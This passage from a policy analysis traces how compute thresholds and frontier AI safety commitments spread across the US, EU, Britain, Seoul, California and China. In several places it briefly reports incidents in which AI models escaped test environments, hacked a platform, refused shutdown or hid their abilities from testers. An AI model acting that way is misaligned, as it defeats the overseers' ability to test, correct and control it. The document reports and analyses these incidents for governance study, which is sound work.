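Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which was not close to passing in mid-2026, has no compute threshold. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Tests based on spending or revenue don't become obsolete when algorithms improve, and a company can't avoid them by training a slightly smaller model. But they would miss a small, efficient firm with a dangerous model and cover a rich company whose models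 are harmless.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting how much compute each company uses to improve its models in any way. This would cover the experiments that make companies more efficient, which a limit on single training runs does not. Deciding which work counts is difficult because a company would have reason to describe its research as safety work. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow.

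California may be moving away from size as the main test. In November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which the state said did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Standards for all companies would remove the need to set a threshold, but regulators would again have to find a way to spare small firms, which thresholds were meant to do.

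### Who chose the numbers?

The expert network best explains the American figure. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ as an example in July 2023, RAND staff helped with the order that autumn, and the order used the same number. California legislators then copied the order's language. This was a transfer between governments, but it needed no summit or agreement because the clause was public. Of the three policies, this one is closest to what Dolowitz and Marsh call copying, although California copied only the definition and attached different duties to it.

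Company influence explains the limits on who is covered better than it explains the compute numbers. Altman had suggested a compute threshold to senators, but he preferred one based on capabilities. Lobbyists in Brussels wanted a higher threshold and did not get it. California's cost and revenue tests are more favourable to business, and legislators raised the revenue figure fivefold while considering the bill. Those tests mainly protect start-ups and smaller developers, so the largest AI companies gained little from them directly.

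The US government's power can't explain the later adoptions of 10²⁶. California's legislators put the number in SB 1047 while Biden's order was in force, but it became law in California, New York and South Korea only after President Trump had revoked the order, and his administration opposed state laws of this kind. The EU's market power doesn't explain the adoptions either, because none of the three chose the EU's number. Competition for investment may have mattered in South Korea, since a high threshold combined with two further tests places almost no burden on Korean developers. That would have been a reason to choose 10²⁶ even without a foreign example, so the Korean number is weaker evidence of borrowing than California's wording.

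The EU's figure is the hardest to explain. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed his order, so they could see the American threshold and chose a lower one. They may have wanted to cover GPT-4, as Heim and Koessler's reading suggests, or 10²⁵ may have been a compromise between those who wanted a higher threshold and those who wanted none. Drafts from the last weeks of the negotiations would show which explanation is right.

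## How company promises spread and became law in some places

California and the EU impose new duties on the developer of a model that crosses a compute threshold, and most of those duties began as promises that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024. The central idea is that a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and says in advance which safeguards it will add if the tests find them. The promises companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered the first two steps. A non-profit and one company added the third two months later, and by the end of 2025 all three were part of European guidance and a Californian statute.

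### Tests without consequences

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July promises. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight of them. The companies would red-team new models with outside help, share information about risks with each other and governments, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward people who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, study risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

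The companies agreed to test for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias. They did not promise to do anything in particular if a test found one of these dangers. A company could find that its model made weapons easier to build, report this, release the model anyway and arguably still have kept all eight commitments. The promises about testing and reporting applied only to models "more powerful than any currently released models", so they did not cover models that were already released.

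In September eight more companies signed, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. Few of them were likely to build anything stronger than GPT-4, so under the July wording they would have promised very little. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) therefore covers any model stronger than the company's own best one. But it is looser in other ways, since red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with "contractual obligations", and companies must consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These changes read like amendments from company lawyers, though nobody has published the drafts. Apple signed in July 2024.

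### A promise to stop

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first frontier safety framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put Claude 2, then its best model, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much more useful to a criminal than a search engine. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

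Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would secure its weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. It would release the model only if experts attacked it and found no risk of catastrophe. If the company could build a model before it could meet these standards, it would pause training or delay the release. It left level 4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training its first level 3 model.

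Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the testing organisation that later became METR, with "originating and spearheading" the approach, and named Paul Christiano as one of the people developing it. It also said that its level 2 safeguards overlapped substantially with the July White House promises. The policy was what Dolowitz and Marsh call a combination, because it placed ARC Evals' thresholds above a base of safeguards from those promises.

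### Canada, Britain and the G7

Three sets of officials published texts of their own in the next six weeks, and they borrowed very different amounts.

Canada's code came first, on 27 September, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023). Like the White House promises, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) includes red-teaming, watermarks and public information about what a system can and can't do, but it shares almost none of their wording. It distinguishes firms that develop a system from firms that operate it. It also includes third-party audits before release, a published description of the training data and a record of incidents, but leaves out model weights and thresholds. Most of the early signatories that the department listed were Canadian organisations, such as BlackBerry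 and the AI company Cohere, which also signed the White House text that month. Canadian officials may have taken only the idea of asking companies for promises from Washington.

British officials borrowed more openly. UK Parliament lists seven companies that published safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and they were the same seven that had made the July promises at the White House. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that they published the policies on 27 October at the technology secretary's request.

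The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) appeared on the same day, as a guide to what a good policy might contain. It describes nine processes and attributes six of them to the July commitments. Officials added two, on monitoring misuse and checking training data, and put "responsible capability scaling" at the top of the list. Under this process, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards for each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Its name and content closely resemble those of the policy Anthropic had published five weeks earlier. But the idea may have come from ARC Evals instead, which was helping the British taskforce prepare for the summit at the time.

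The British government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", but Anthropic read the document as more supportive than that. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that Britain had "advocated for" the approach, and hoped that every frontier developer would adopt such a policy.

The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October. The White House had said in July that it would work with allies on an international code, and parts of the G7's text are nearly copied from the American one. The two texts list dangers in nearly the same order and words. Both qualify the entry on hacking with "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications", and both ask for an insider threat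 programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* also said that the code built on the July promises and extended them beyond the United States.

The G7 negotiators added nuclear weapons, disinformation, personal data, copyright, and the danger of a chain reaction that could affect a whole city. They also asked companies to disclose their policies for managing risk. The negotiators did not include thresholds, which Britain, a G7 member, had recommended three days earlier.

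### What the companies accepted at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 combined the American and British texts. Their opening, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes through all eight White House promises in their original order. Their definition of frontier AI is almost word for word the one in the British paper of October 2023. One small change suggests that the drafters also used the G7 code, since both it and the Seoul text have "the world's greatest challenges" where the American text has "society's greatest challenges".

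The rest of the Seoul text puts the ideas of ARC Evals and Anthropic into general language. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and describe the safeguards that would keep a model below them. If no safeguard could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the summit in France the following February. Eight months after Anthropic wrote its own policy in the US, sixteen companies on three continents accepted these terms, including Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

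The table compares the texts with the July 2023 promises. It includes the accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

| Text | Testing | Outside scrutiny | Model weights | Risk thresholds | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Red-teaming for listed dangers | Outside experts help; rewards for finding flaws | Limit access, guard against insiders | None | A report on each significant new model |
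| Anthropic, September 2023 | Added: regular tests for signs of the next level | Carried over | Carried over, and stricter at level 3 | Added, with a promise to pause | Added: the policy itself |
| Canada, September 2023 | Similar, in new words | Added: third-party audits before release | None | None | Added: a description of training data |
| Britain, October 2023 | Carried over | Added: tell government when a model reaches a threshold | Carried over | Included, with preparations to pause | Added: companies' safety policies |
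| G7, October 2023 | Carried over, with more dangers | Carried over | Carried over, partly word for word | None | Added: risk management policies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Carried over | Added: evaluations by home governments, as appropriate | Carried over | Included, with a promise not to deploy | Added: a safety framework |
| White House, September 2026 | Internal controls during training and use | Added: outside auditor and board committee | None reported | None reported | None reported |

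### Two routes into law

The EU turned the promises into a way of complying with its existing AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail about how. The Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies that detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the text. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has the same duties and must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

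The European code's drafters came partly from the expert network that had been active in 2023. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names Yoshua Bengio as chair of one of the working groups behind the safety chapter and Markus Anderljung as vice-chair of another. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that any developer can copy. METR had proposed such frameworks two years earlier, and it based this one mainly on the European chapter.

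Of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul, eight appear on the European Commission's list of signatories to the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Inflection and all five companies from South Korea, the Emirates and China are not on the list. Some of these seven may sell few advanced models in Europe.

Meta's refusal is more revealing, because Meta had also made the White House promises but would not make safety promises that a regulator could hold it to. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code also has a chapter on copyright, which may have been part of the objection, but Meta could have accepted the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

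California left the content of the frameworks to the companies. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). California can penalise a company for breaking its own rules or making false statements about them, but not for choosing lenient rules. Even for the smallest company that must publish a framework, the maximum penalty for a violation is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

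Officials in Europe can reject a framework as inadequate, but they have to judge technical documents from companies that understand the models better than they do. California's attorney general has the easier job of comparing what a company wrote with what it did, but a company can stay out of trouble there by promising less.

### Did companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases from their text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

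The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Only three questions covered weights, and the companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points on them.

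A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a firm has good reason not to reveal how it guards its model weights. Some signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights to protect. A high score is also hard to interpret, since OpenAI might have done the same things without any promise. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They mainly criticize the design of the commitments, which the White House obtained without creating any way to check them. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, suit each company's role, and require public evidence, such as a progress report after six months.

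Compliance with the Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Twenty had signed by then, so at least eight were late. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which were the main thing Seoul had added. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

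Where companies do set thresholds, outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola and colleagues compared how three leading developers handle cyberattack thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do, such as attack reasonably well-defended targets without human help. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies tested it honestly. OpenAI also has a higher "Critical" threshold with no equivalent at the other two companies, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

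This matters because a company with a weak or vague threshold can release a model sooner while claiming the same commitment to safety as its rivals, who then come under pressure to loosen their own. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, expressed as expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance of success (P) and the harm from each success (h), then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI:

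Added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

In a hypothetical example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success causes $1 million of harm, for a total of $200 million. If a model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the total rises to $450 million, so the model has added $250 million of harm. Regulators could set one limit on added harm and apply it to every company, whatever the wording of its framework.

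The method is better developed than the numbers. Anterola and colleagues chose most of their cyber inputs by judgement, for illustration, and found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any limit. But officials had anticipated the problem the researchers describe. The British paper of 2023 asked for thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one. The companies that signed at Seoul accepted a weaker version of this. Nearly three years after the British paper, companies often still rely on private tests that outsiders can't check.

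### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic expected its level 3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy with version 3.0, a "comprehensive rewrite" according to the version history reproduced by Longterm Wiki, and dropped the promise to pause. Anterola and colleagues report that it also dropped cyberattacks as a risk category, which earlier versions had listed without setting a threshold.

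One defence of the change is that a pause by a single company achieves little if its competitors carry on. Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says in its framework that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. A company that believes this can consistently drop a promise to pause alone and ask for a law instead, as Dario Amodei later did. A less generous reading is that the promise lasted until keeping it seemed likely to hurt the company. Both may be true, and both suggest that a voluntary promise to pause is weakest when competition is close, because that is when a company would lose the most by pausing.

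The rewrite is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, under which Anthropic had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic did publish its reasons, but no government had the power to decide whether they were good enough.

Six weeks later Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, although its policy had no threshold for hacking at the time. The company was willing to hold back a product without having promised to, which shows how little of its behaviour a reader could have predicted from its framework. Other companies expect to keep rewriting their frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, says to expect significant revisions.

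### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which had signed the earlier promises in July 2023, did not sign.

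The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor will make its own assessment. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from the other three layers. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

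Much of this repeats the companies' promises from 2023, which covered the same weapons and hacking risks, gave outsiders a role and included a forum for shared standards. The board committee is new, and so is a promise to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links that promise to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models got out of their test environments. The layers of checks resemble the way large companies check their accounts more than a safety framework. Canada had asked developers for "multiple lines of defence", including outside audits, in its code three years earlier, though there is no evidence that the White House took the idea from there.

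Mascellino's summary of the accord contains no promise to publish anything, secure model weights, label AI-generated content or study bias, all of which companies had promised in 2023. It also doesn't mention the thresholds from Seoul. The outside auditor could improve on the 2023 red-teaming, because an auditor examines the whole system of controls and not just one model. But the auditor will report to the company's board. Wang and colleagues could score the earlier promises because companies had published documents about their models, and scoring this accord the same way would be much harder.

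Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes the comparison "It's almost like a constitution", which overstates the accord's force because it creates no legal duty. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI open.

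### Trials for a law, or a substitute for one?

Governments have usually defended such promises as temporary. The White House called the July 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation replaced them. The G7 asked companies to act while governments developed "more enduring" approaches. Wang and colleagues write that during a voluntary period companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal liability, and follow the same practice in countries with different laws. Safety frameworks support this defence. In September 2023 nobody knew whether a company could run one, and by 2025 legislators had a dozen examples. California's law, which makes companies follow frameworks of their own design, would have been hard to write without those examples.

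The opposing argument is that promises reduce the pressure to legislate. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Canada's voluntary code outlasted the bill meant to replace it, but the code explains little of the bill's failure. Officials meant the 2023 code to apply until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was already before Parliament when the code appeared. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* recounts. In Europe, the Commission proposed its law in 2021, before any of these promises, and the promises did not stop legislators from passing it.

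The accusation fits the 2026 accord better, because the companies signed it while calls for stricter rules were growing. But the accord did not end the argument, since Amodei signed it and still proposed legislation in November.

Governments ran these trials poorly, which both sides tend to overlook. A trial is useful to legislators only if somebody records the results, and neither the White House nor the Seoul hosts set up a body to do that. Researchers later recorded some of the results, but they had access only to public documents. As a result, California and the EU knew that companies could write safety frameworks but had little evidence that the frameworks made any model safer.

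### Who deserves the credit?

The expert network has the best claim to the idea of attaching safeguards to thresholds. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, and ARC Evals was working with the British taskforce when the government recommended the same approach. Anderljung later helped draft the European version. The network's role here is better documented than its role in creating the safety institutes.

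Officials have the best claim to credit for the wording. The G7 took passages from the White House, as clear a case of copying between governments as any in frontier AI policy, and British and Korean officials then combined the American promises with the British thresholds. Deadlines also helped. Britain got seven companies to publish policies in the week before Bletchley, and the Seoul commitments made the next summit, in France, the deadline for publishing frameworks. However, officials copied the older list of tests most faithfully, and the G7 left out the thresholds.

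AI companies provided a working example, which neither experts nor officials could. Once Anthropic had adopted a framework, the British government could describe the approach as one that several companies were already putting into action. Companies also had the most say over how strict the promises were, because each chose its own thresholds and Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without asking anyone.

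Market size and state power best explain where the promises became law. The EU has a market that developers want to sell in, and California is home to many of them. Canada has neither advantage and still has only its voluntary code. Power explains less about how demanding the rules are. The US federal government has more power over these companies than the EU or California does, but it made no enforceable demands of them in September 2026.

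## Borrowing or separate invention: China and India

Most of the governments that adopted institutes, thresholds or company promises had close ties to London, Washington or Brussels, so it is hard to tell what they would have done alone. According to the separate-invention hypothesis, they would have done much the same, because any government facing a powerful technology that its makers can't fully predict will want tests before release, reports of accidents and extra care with the most dangerous products.

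Countries with weaker ties, such as China and India, offer a way to test the hypothesis. If it is right, their policies should share general aims with Western ones but grow out of domestic law, and some should be older than the Western versions. If these countries borrowed, the similarities should appear after a known contact and extend to wording, structure or particular tests.

China and India are the best available cases for telling borrowing from separate invention, though neither was isolated. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither took part in the smaller session on testing models or helped launch the network of AI safety institutes a year later.

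### A Chinese counterpart for foreign institutes

Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. Some of its members test models, but the association's main job is to represent China in talks with other countries' institutes.

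The idea of such a body almost certainly came from abroad. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the prospect of a Chinese safety institute after remarks by the US-based researcher Max Tegmark. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, publicly presented the association as equivalent to the foreign institutes. Its founders wrote in their launch document that other countries had set up institutes to speed up "evaluation, research, and standard setting". Singer and colleagues see a parallel with the British institute's three functions, but only the first two match, because the third was exchanging information.

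China's motive for forming the association looks more like imitation than learning. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the network of AI safety institutes had left China out, and interprets the association as a bid to be included.

The network structure was probably a Chinese choice. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" at the United Nations in September 2024, so the structure can't have been modelled on the similar ones that France and India announced in January 2025, just before the Paris launch. A network also spared the government from picking one of the competing groups. In Dolowitz and Marsh's terms this is inspiration, because the Chinese founders took the prompt and the diplomatic role but not the testing laboratory.

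The launch document also differs between English and Chinese in ways that can affect what a researcher concludes. In the English version, the founders ask for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while in the Chinese version they ask for early warning about such systems, with no word for thresholds. A translator may have added the word for clarity, but thresholds are the central idea of the Seoul commitments, and the word appears only in the text that foreigners would read. The name also differs, with safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

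### Promises and frameworks

In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, seventeen Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments that an industry alliance had drawn up under the industry ministry's guidance. They included Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, none of which had signed at Seoul. Singer and colleagues call the text a domestic version of the Seoul commitments.

The Chinese companies' commitments partly resemble those made at Seoul. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) translates passages in which the companies promise to assess models before release and to keep testing them throughout their lifecycle, with "red teaming, and alignment checks". The Seoul signatories also promised assessment across the lifecycle, and the Chinese commitments use the vocabulary of Western AI safety research. But the translated passages contain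 no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a model. In July 2025 the alliance added a pledge to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also from July 2025, is much closer to the Western company frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research body, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it as an example for developers to follow. Its "yellow lines" give early warning of dangerous abilities and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

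| Text | What triggers stricter treatment | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A model reaches the next safety level | Stronger safeguards, or a pause |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A risk reaches a threshold the company has set | Safeguards, or no development or release |
| Chinese companies, December 2024 | No threshold reported | Prompt repair of flaws |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | A model nears a yellow line or crosses a red one | More protection and oversight at yellow; possible limits on development or release at red |
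| Official Chinese framework, September 2026 | A grade based on the setting, the system's intelligence and the scale of use | Measures matched to the grade |

The strongest evidence of borrowing is in the details of the tests. For biological risks, the Shanghai framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of test questions from American research groups. Chinese researchers could have come up with the idea of a danger line independently, but they could not have come up with those same tests. Concordia also had a direct link to the international debate through its researcher Kwan Yee Ng, who helped write the International AI Safety Report.

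Chinese companies' practices have changed less than the policy documents. Three Chinese companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, but according to Zhang and colleagues, none has published the safety framework it promised. They also cite a Concordia survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Western signatories missed the Seoul deadline too, so the failure to publish is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies had borrowed the idea.

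### What China already had

Separate invention better explains Chinese law. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This requirement began three months before Britain and the United States announced institutes that could only ask for access. The Chinese assessors mainly look for different dangers, though. Providers must show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights. These rules followed others on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and their main purpose was to control information.

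China's emergency planning for AI also has domestic origins. Chinese law divides the response to any disaster into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, much like the cycles Western emergency planners use. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, took its four phases from that law and applied them to generative AI in a draft guide in December 2024. The guide lists ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

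Foreign contact may still have encouraged officials to write the guide. Three months before the draft appeared, a group of Chinese and Western experts, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, had called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". But three months is a short time to take up an idea and write a technical guide, so officials may already have been working on it.

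China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force, mixes domestic and international ideas. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was presented as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal launched a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. The 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a governing principle. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the internet regulator's website. Wang's laboratory had published its own framework on loss of control two months before the official update, so ideas from the international debate may have reached the regulator through Chinese researchers. Nobody has published drafts that would confirm this.

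Some Chinese experts describe the framework as partly borrowed. One told China Daily that the 2025 version was "further aligning with international norms". The expert was publicly acknowledging those norms, but China Daily is an English-language newspaper for foreign readers, so an expert quoted in it has a reason to stress openness.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's report on the release, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names only Chinese bodies among the drafters. But TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The drafters credit "industry reports" without naming a company, though the incidents resemble those that American developers have disclosed. This is knowledge about the technology rather than about another government's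 policy, so it isn't policy transfer as Dolowitz and Marsh define it. The box supports a modified form of the separate-invention hypothesis, in which officials in different countries read the same alarming reports and respond through their own institutions.

The wording of version 3.0 points to a source in Beijing. Its opening sentence repeats, without attribution, a sentence from Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026. Another sentence, on building systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, appears word for word in a 16 November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal.

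### The *Qiushi* essay

*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026) matters mainly as a sign of how far official language has moved. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

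Those warnings sound like the ones Western researchers had made for years, but the policy advice does not follow theirs. Qing Yuan writes that there is no mature experience of governing AI to copy and that nobody should push a single regulatory template on other countries. The essay doesn't call for slower development. Much of it is about risks that cross borders and countries' slow, fragmented efforts to agree on rules. Qing also criticises export controls and how small a part poorer countries play in writing those rules.

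jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Two months earlier, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had found that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. The two accounts are compatible, since an official can believe that AI might escape control and also that the state can prevent it.

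### The people who met

The documented contacts between Chinese and Western experts involve a few people with good access to the Chinese government. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, which Fu Ying leads, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. Yao, a Turing Award winner, is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on several public warnings about advanced AI, including the September 2024 call for emergency preparedness. Chinese scientists also signed a joint letter in Oxford in October 2023, shortly before their government sent a delegation to Bletchley.

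Chinese organisations also study other countries' AI policies systematically, so Chinese policymakers had ample opportunity to borrow. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reviews AI governance around the world in its *2025 Annual Overview & Action Recommendations* (2025). Its head, Xue, advises China's State Council. In November 2025, a report from a state-affiliated research academy referred to risk frameworks from the EU, Britain and the leading developers.

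But their concern about control began before most of these contacts. In 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, an advisory committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. The Brookings talks had started by then, so even this text was not entirely free of foreign influence.

The two main studies favor different explanations. Singer and colleagues describe the association as a case of international ideas spreading to China, but also recommend "parallel evolution" as a model for cooperation. Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's. "Independently" is too strong, because their own evidence includes Chinese companies that signed at Seoul. Zhang and colleagues are also trying to persuade Chinese regulators to require safety frameworks, and regulators may find the idea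 more attractive if it already seems Chinese.

Chinese experts probably borrowed most where they dealt with foreigners and least where the state exercised its own authority. The Shanghai framework is very likely an emulation of Western company frameworks, and the association is very likely a case of inspiration. The industry commitments probably emulate the Seoul commitments, although the law already required part of what the companies promised. The content rules and the four-phase emergency system are domestic. The official framework is mostly domestic too, but its concern about loss of control probably comes partly from the international debate.

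### India's institute

India took up the idea of an institute later than the first adopters and openly considered changing it. In September 2024 Rudra Chaudhuri of the Carnegie Endowment published an essay called *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes: The India Way*. IAPS cites it as observing that people in India accepted that safety mattered but cared most about what AI would do for health, education and agriculture. According to Tech Policy Press, the government had announced consultations on an institute by late October, when seven other jurisdictions already had something similar.

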